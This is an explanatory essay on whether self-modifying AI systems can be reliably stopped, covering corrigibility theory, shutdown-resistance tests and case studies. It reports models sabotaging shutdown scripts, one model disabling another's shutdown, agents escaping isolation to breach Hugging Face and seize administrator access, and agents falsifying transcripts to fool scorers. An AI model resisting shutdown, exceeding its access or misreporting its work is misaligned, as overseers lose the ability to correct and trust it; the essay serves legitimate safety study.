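In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. An assistant has code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

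| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, agreeing gives −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, agreeing gives +2 on average, so the person agrees. The expected result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

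The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an expected result of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though the assistant shares the person's goal and the person reasons perfectly.

The assistant defers again if it can report what it has seen. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can pass on its entire observation, the human can make every decision without loss. In the example, the single word "old" or "new" is enough. The human then approves only the two matching combinations, and the expected result rises to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Partial measures are less dependable, because Garber and colleagues also constructed cases in which giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange short messages made the assistant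 defer less often.

When a system modifies itself, the gap between its information and its supervisor's tends to widen, because the system has a record of each change and the supervisor may have read only a summary. A full report would restore the case for deferring to the supervisor, but nobody can read full reports from thousands of copies at once.

### Learning without avoiding interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them in the warehouse. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding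 on average than sorting, so the robot learns to stay in. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has in effect taught it to avoid the place where people switch it off.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as the press of a button that forces the agent to follow a different policy for a while. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however people interrupt it, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

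Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step they move that estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
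- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

When someone interrupts the agent, it takes the forced action. Sarsa learns from the action actually taken, so its estimate of the earlier choice's value includes the effect of the interruption, while Q-learning's estimate does not.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. One task gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and is never interrupted. Another gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the operator can interrupt it and force a step with no reward. The first task is worth 1.8. The second is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions happen at least half the time. Sarsa learns this lower value and settles on the first task, whereas Q-learning keeps the value of 2 and returns to the second. A variant called Safe Sarsa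 fixes this with a small change, using the action that the agent would have chosen in place of the forced one.

The proof requires the agent to keep exploring every situation, so interruptions must happen at random and become near-certain only slowly. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker version to an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether *policy search*, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating values, can easily be made safe in this way. This matters because developers now commonly train language models with methods of this family.

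Safe interruptibility also assumes that the button works. It keeps an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't ensure that an interruption will force the intended behaviour. If a system can edit the code that enforces interruptions, something else has to keep it from changing that code.

An exact copy of a safely interruptible agent is also safely interruptible, because it has the same learning rule. A modified version may lose this property through a change to a single line, and ordinary selection could favour that change. In the example, the agent that avoids interruptions collects a reward of 1.8, while the safely interruptible one collects less than 1.75. A self-improvement process that measures reward while people are interrupting the agents would therefore keep the agent that avoids interruptions.

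Another problem can arise when several copies learn side by side, a setting that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines. If people often stop one robot in a doorway, a second robot finds the doorway blocked and may learn to keep away from places where people stop robots. It can learn this from the first robot's interruptions even if its learning rule perfectly ignores its own.

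### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues introduced *corrigibility* as a broader aim. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Nayebi (2026) calls this a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value.

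For the special case of a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues turned the idea into five requirements on the system's utility function, or score:

1. It must give the system a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the system a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It must not give the system a reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
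4. It must favour building successors and sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the system should pursue its normal goal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third requirement, on the ground that a system about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. A pump program that detects its own faulty valve and asks the operator to cut the power would break that requirement but help meet the condition of awareness.

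Soares and colleagues reject penalties as a way to meet the list. A designer could subtract points for blocking the button, for deception and for building agents without buttons, but the system would still gain by avoiding shutdown and would search for ways that the penalties don't cover. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather have a system that never searches for ways to avoid shutdown.

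For language models, developers have to rely mostly on training. *The Veto Variable* describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. This is plausible while the training lasts. But a later round of self-improvement that rewards only coding scores does not reward deference or penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, and refusals of harmful requests have already become less common in agents that learned this way.

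### Making a system indifferent to the button

The most direct attempt to meet the five requirements combines two scores. The system uses its normal score, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown score, U_S, if somebody does. U_S is hard to set. Suppose normal work is worth 100. If shutting down is worth 50, the system gains by protecting itself from the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it gains by having someone press the button, and might do something alarming to make that happen. Setting both to 100 works only until the system's prospects change. If it finds a way to do work worth 200, for example, it has a reason to resist shutdown again.

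*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two sides level. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system adds a correction to its shutdown score for each action a it might take:

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses the button, given a] − E[U_S if somebody does, given a].

When someone presses the shutdown button, the correction adds to the system's score what it would have expected to gain by carrying on and subtracts what it expects from shutting down. The expected score is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the system won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press because the correction is already fixed and shutting down scores best.

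Arbital's *Utility indifference* aims, in part, for an AI that preserves its switch even when it can modify itself, but the formula fails to achieve this. Suppose a system is writing a program to run heavy machinery. A version that obeys stop commands takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the score for normal work from 100 to 99. The other version ignores stop commands, which carries a penalty of −1,000 in the shutdown score.

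| Program for the machinery | Value if nobody presses the button | Shutdown score if somebody does | Correction | Total if somebody presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys stop commands | 99 | 0 | +99 | 99 |
| Ignores stop commands | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The correction cancels the whole punishment, so the system chooses the program that ignores stop commands. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however severe the punishment. An indifferent system will therefore obey its own shutdown button but may have no successors that obey theirs. An exact copy would preserve its scores, but the system rewrites its own code by the same rule it uses to write new programs, so it would drop its shutdown behaviour to save the slightest effort.

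The formula has a second flaw. Until the system observes whether the button has been pressed, it plans as if nobody will press it, and it can exploit that. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The system could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction gives the system the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The system has arranged to be shut down whenever it gets bad news. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news so that people press it.

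Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second flaw, but they considered the first more fundamental. A system that spends effort on keeping its successors obedient can't also act exactly like an ordinary maximiser until someone presses the button. Someone has to decide how much effort it should spend, and the amount can't be unlimited, since the system might then use up vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

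Later papers claim to improve on earlier proposals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser and proves, within a detailed model, that the layer counteracts the maximiser's incentive to resist changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one under which the system accepts updates, but the method needs a separate extension to cover newly created agents.

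### Comparing only runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley concentrates on two requirements set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the button press. He proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*. It would prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

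Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between filling 10 tanks in one hour and filling 50 in five, one extra tank in the shorter run would make it choose that run. An agent with no preference between the two runs would still have none after the extra tank was added. Designers therefore don't have to make the two runs exactly equal in value, which utility indifference requires.

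Suppose the agent can leave its switch alone or give up the time it takes to fill one tank to disable it.

| | Tanks filled if it runs for one hour | Tanks filled if it runs for five hours | Chance of the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 | 50 | 50% |
| Disables the switch | 9 | 49 | 99% |

An ordinary maximiser expects 30 tanks if it leaves the switch alone and 48.6 if it disables it, so it disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each run length. Leaving the switch alone is better in both cases, with 10 tanks against 9 in the shorter run and 50 against 49 in the longer one, and the agent gives no weight to the higher chance of a longer run that comes with disabling the switch.

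*Corrigibility Transformation* makes two criticisms of the method. The first is that the agent may perform worse than an ordinary one. For example, an hour of maintenance might cut the output of a one-hour run from 10 tanks to 5 but raise that of a five-hour run from 50 to 80. Neither doing the maintenance nor skipping it is better at both lengths, so the agent has no preference for maintenance, even if a shutdown is very unlikely. The second is that the method treats a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as a certainty, so an agent that has just received the command may keep preparing for a future that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

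Other researchers combine the approach with the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a robot serves a human whose preferences it has to infer. The paper argues that safety needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

Successors are a weak point, since neither of Thornley's two requirements mentions them. Suppose a run ends when the original agent stops. Given two one-hour runs, the agent would prefer the one in which it leaves behind a copy that goes on to fill 40 more tanks, because both runs count as the same length. To prevent this, designers would have to count a run as continuing until the last copy or successor has stopped, and the agent would need a reliable way to recognise its own successors. A modified version of the agent also keeps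 the property only if it keeps the gaps in its preferences, and a programmer or the agent itself could easily mistake those gaps for a defect and fill them in.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi's proposal explicitly covers successors. He argues that no single reward signal of the usual kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment. He instead gives the agent five separate scores. From highest to lowest priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

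The agent adds the scores, but the weights keep lower priorities from outweighing obedience. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and +1. Waiting for approval scores +10 on obedience and acting alone scores −10, a difference of 20. Acting alone could gain at most 12 points for honesty, 5 for caution and 2 for the task, and it can't gain on the remaining score because it bypasses the switch. Those gains total at most 19, so waiting always scores higher.

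For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights defers, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and otherwise does its task as well as it can. If the agent has only learned approximations of the scores, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors. However, such an agent asks permission for everything. People could not respond to every request from the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest platform, and a supervisor who approves every request by reflex no longer meets the condition of vigilance.

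The designers make the agent pass on its values, so every agent it creates receives the same five scores. This is the most straightforward of these proposals' answers to the inheritance problem, because copying a specification is much easier than proving that a different design will behave well. However, successors must use the same scores, and people have to keep the agent from accessing the mechanism that passes them on.

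The guarantee for many steps covers only agents that hardly plan ahead, whereas the worry about avoiding shutdown concerns systems that plan well ahead. The guarantee requires the safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights (with the last multiplied by the largest possible task value) and γ is the discount factor. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the rules for choosing weights make M more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/9, which means γ is below 0.1. Such an agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of its present value, and a reward two steps ahead at less than a hundredth.

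Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the five scores. He proves, by a reduction from the halting problem, that no procedure can decide for every such altered agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Stronger oversight does not remove this limit if the guarantee has to last forever.

The problem becomes tractable when it is limited to a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that a verifier can then check efficiently whether an agent will violate corrigibility, using a method that makes random choices and has a small chance of error. The verifier doesn't need to see the developer's private data. He considers the method practical for the lengths of text that testers now examine, which run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

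The check needs a description of the agent's environment, which is available for a closed simulation but not for the open internet. Within the described environment, the check covers any changes the agent makes to itself before the deadline, because the verifier examines what the agent does as it changes. An agent will still pass the check if it first misbehaves one step after the deadline. An operator could renew the check before each deadline and stop the system if it doesn't pass, but this works only if the current version, and every copy of it, still stops when ordered to.

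## Do AI systems stop when told, and can people act in time?

Researchers have found that whether a language model stops on command depends on the model and the wording of the command. Even a system that would obey can do harm if people don't stop it in time. A trading firm in 2012 and OpenAI in July 2026 both had ways to stop their software, but used them only after most of the damage had happened.

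### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests. A language model worked through simple questions on a computer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that, partway through, the model learned that requesting the next question would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions, which meant it had got around the script.

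*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs in the first tests in 2025, when it had no instruction to accept shutdown. After Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Even a model that complied in 100 out of 100 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%.

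Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. The rates differed greatly between models and changed with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction. Models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the *system prompt*, the text a model receives before the user's request, than when it was in the user's message. This complicates human override because developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt and would want to put a shutdown rule there too.

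### What a clearer instruction changes

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down during Palisade's test. It attributes the model's interference with the shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish answering the questions, which the model had treated as its main goal, rather than to self-preservation. When the prompt stated that complying with the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. A forum post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, likewise describes simple scenarios in which models always complied when their instructions contained no conflicting goals.

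Palisade had also told models, in a much firmer instruction quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, that they must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Interference generally became less common, but o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, and Grok 4's rate of sabotage rose from 93% to 97%. Ambiguous instructions are therefore a good explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's interference but not for Grok 4's.

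None of this shows that any model has a drive to survive, since a learned tendency to finish tasks would be enough to explain the behavior. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer wording should help a model that misunderstood which instruction took priority, but it may do little for one that training has taught to finish no matter what. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether models given a clarified instruction would interfere again under greater pressure to finish or with a different shutdown mechanism.

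An agent that edits its own prompts could also lose the clarification, since keeping it earns no points on a coding test. A switch outside the agent's reach, such as the power supply to the developer's own servers, doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. Palisade's tests don't measure that kind of control.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people might draw from these results: that some leading systems now resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will probably do so unless developers intervene, and that some will do so even when the consequence is an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests support the first claim but provide little support for the third, since only a set of simple questions was at stake. The paper adds that, apart from one model, most of Palisade's results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

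Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in more recent tests, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. The prompts in these tests didn't stress the importance of a goal. In earlier, separate tests, Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished without such language, which they noted business users almost never include in their prompts. The Gemini 3 Flash result comes from a staged scenario, so the rate may be much lower in ordinary use. Still, it suggests that an operator who relies on one AI system to shut down another should test whether the first will do it.

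### Noticing a fault and taking over

People also need time to respond, and researchers have measured this most thoroughly in automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined the results of 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a phone or similar device. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, gave 26 drivers no reason to hurry, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 80 metres in the first study's average time and nearly 800 metres in the second study's longest. A handover that allows only the average time would leave many drivers too little time to take over.

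Drivers also need time to regain proper control after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, some took up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. They had to work out their own speed and where the other cars were, much as the night operator of a water tank has to learn what the pump is now connected to.

Most of these experiments measure response time from the moment the car signals the driver to take over. Without a warning, a person first has to notice the fault, and people who rely on a machine often don't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some volunteers in a simulated flight task had an automatic aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for volunteers who faced the same events without the aid.

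Steady performance makes faults harder to catch. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people noticed about a third of an automatic system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but more than 80% when it varied. A self-improving system could therefore weaken human supervision by failing less often, because supervisors would have less reason to look closely and less practice at intervening.

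### Is human oversight a false reassurance?

Ben Green argues that such findings undermine policies that rely on people to supervise governments' automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of these policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only the bad recommendations. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a poor system because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it goes wrong.

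Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the justification and evidence.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that oversight can work if the supervisor has enough power over the system, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control and intentions suited to the role. On their account, Green's evidence does not mean that oversight is always useless. But his main demand still applies, because somebody has to show that the four conditions hold, and show it again when the system changes.

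### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Its servers still held the code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped that feature from sending more small orders when the customer's order was filled. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never tested the old feature again.

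In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old feature. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, they started the old feature, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. After the market opened at 9:30, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in roughly 45 minutes.

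Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits that applied. This account had a $2 million limit, but trading didn't stop automatically when the account exceeded it.

While technicians looked for the cause, SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still contained the old feature, so they began to fail as the eighth had. If orders reached all eight servers equally, this change could have made the fault eight times as frequent.

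Restoring an earlier version is usually a sensible response to a bad update. At Knight it made things worse because incoming orders now used an old setting with a new meaning, so the earlier code was no longer safe to run. Engineers who keep an approved version of a self-modifying system should therefore retest it with the inputs, tools and other programs that will be in use when it is restored.

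Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. Staff could have done this, but Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The final loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of trading, including the time staff spent on diagnosis. An operator who misreads a system's state can therefore leave a working override unused, or make matters worse by using other controls.

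Stopping didn't leave Knight in a safe state either. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

### The breach of Hugging Face

At Knight, one program made the same mistake over and over. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

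In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Both were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

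METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave notes for one another and gain unauthorised internet access. An OpenAI team observes some of this. |
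| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop the test. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity overloads an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, revokes credentials and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
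| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining uses of the research model and related versions. |

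The first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face's systems happened at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to act came about 8 days and 7 hours later. Responders began to stop the agents 5 hours and 34 minutes after that. Detection therefore accounts for about 97% of the delay between the first confirmed leak and the point when responders began to stop the agents.

But OpenAI had already detected related activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and again on 5 July. Although its monitoring showed that something was wrong, staff took until 19 July to recognise that it was serious and decide to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs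 during this period and failed to act on them.

The delay in stopping the runs was shorter, but in the hours after the alert on 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before responders began to shut down the runs.

OpenAI took even longer to find everything it needed to stop. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Operators therefore need a complete register of what is running to stop all of it, just as they would to recall self-copying machines.

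OpenAI's intervention also came too late to end the attack on Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons that METR couldn't determine. OpenAI learned of its role in the attack almost by chance. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

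### Watching many agents at once

The 70,000 messages and files that METR counted spanned about five days, or roughly 550 an hour. A person reading one every ten seconds without a break would get through only 360 an hour, so other programs have to select what people see, as they do on Anthropic's internal platform.

Such programs can work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion. The company also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The models it tried first failed because their providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready in advance. METR also depended on AI for its analysis, but warns that these assistants were often unreliable.

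Supervisors also need records that the agents can't alter. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified commands or results. The trials were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the falsification was meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR's transcripts show that investigators can't assume every record is accurate.

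OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Under the pause rule, the uncertainty of 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test if the alert had counted as severe enough. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, and an hour is still too long to wait with some systems, such as the one that lost Knight its money in 45 minutes.

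OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after it knew what to look for.

### Which conditions failed?

Palisade's tests examined almost only obedience, one of the five conditions for a working override. At Knight and OpenAI, the software stopped when staff finally stopped it, and the failures involved other conditions. OpenAI's report describes no agent that resisted the shutdown, but its responders ended the runs from outside, so they didn't need the agents to cooperate.

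| Condition | Palisade's shutdown tests | Knight Capital | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Not tested | Failed: staff missed the e-mails and misread the cause | Failed: staff saw warning signs but not how serious they were |
| Authority | Unclear in some prompts, which left doubt about the instruction that took priority | Unclear: staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | Unclear: OpenAI has since set out to clarify who may decide to stop |
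| Timing | Not tested | Failed: trading continued for about 45 minutes | Failed: OpenAI acted six days after the attack had ended |
| Obedience | Failed for some models, even with an explicit instruction | Held | Held, as far as OpenAI reports |
| Safe stop | Not tested | Failed: Knight still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions | Failed at first: agents had left behind administrator accounts and credentials that others could use |

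## What do laws and standards on human override require?

A law can require a company to build in a stop command, put someone in charge of it and keep records, but it can't make the program obey. Rules about switches alone would not have been enough at Knight Capital and OpenAI, where staff had ways to stop the software but used them too late. The European Union has the most detailed rules on human override, although the main ones don't apply yet. The US medical device regulator has a way to approve products that will change after they go on sale. Most documents that explicitly mention self-improvement or self-replication are voluntary.

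### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is strictest about *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and in safety components of water and electricity supplies. Most duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system.

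The Act's main rule on override is *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
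- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list covers three of the five conditions for a working override: awareness, obedience and a safe stop. Article 26 covers a fourth, authority, by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not cover the fifth, timing. It requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, but sets no limit on how long a person may take to notice a fault or how long the system may take to halt.

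Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 does not require providers to prevent a system that can rewrite its own code from altering or disabling the stop mechanism.

Suppose the self-improving pump program runs part of a town's water supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component, but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only reduces the pumps' electricity bill would therefore normally fall outside Article 14, unless its failure could, for example, leave a hospital without water. A safe stop would then also have to keep the hospital supplied, so cutting the power alone would not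 be enough.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, objects that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. The experiments on drivers and on users of automatic aids make this a serious objection. Article 14 addresses over-reliance, but people may still trust a machine too much even when they know they tend to.

Many self-modifying agents fall outside Article 14. According to the European Commission, the Act does not treat AI agents as a separate category, and its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. Article 14 would not require a stop button for Shao and colleagues' coding agent, however much its refusal rate fell, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

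### Systems that keep learning

The Act covers some kinds of self-modification through its rules for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The customer service agent that learned to associate refunds with good ratings was in such a loop, although lawyers could dispute whether its output was "biased". Article 15 also allows providers to use backup and fail-safe plans but does not require them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

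Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, it needs another after a *substantial modification*. Recital 128 explains that this means either a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. Changes that a system makes by learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the original conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

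For the pump program, a provider might document that the program may change its rule for setting the pumping rate, but not the monitor, the backup or the valves. Rewriting the rule would then need no new assessment. If the program switched a valve and the change might affect compliance, the Act would treat the result as a new system. But someone has to notice the change first, and an operator who sees only the pumping rate would miss it.

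Providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most listed high-risk uses, but some biometric systems and some regulated products need an outside assessor. A provider can therefore often decide which future changes to allow and also judge whether they are safe.

The Act is less clear about who is responsible when a system changes itself. If a deployer or another company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, it becomes the provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These rules work when a person or company made the change. But when a program rewrites itself on a deployer's computers, the original provider can point out that the deployer was running it, and the deployer can point out that the provider built in the ability. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr,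 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

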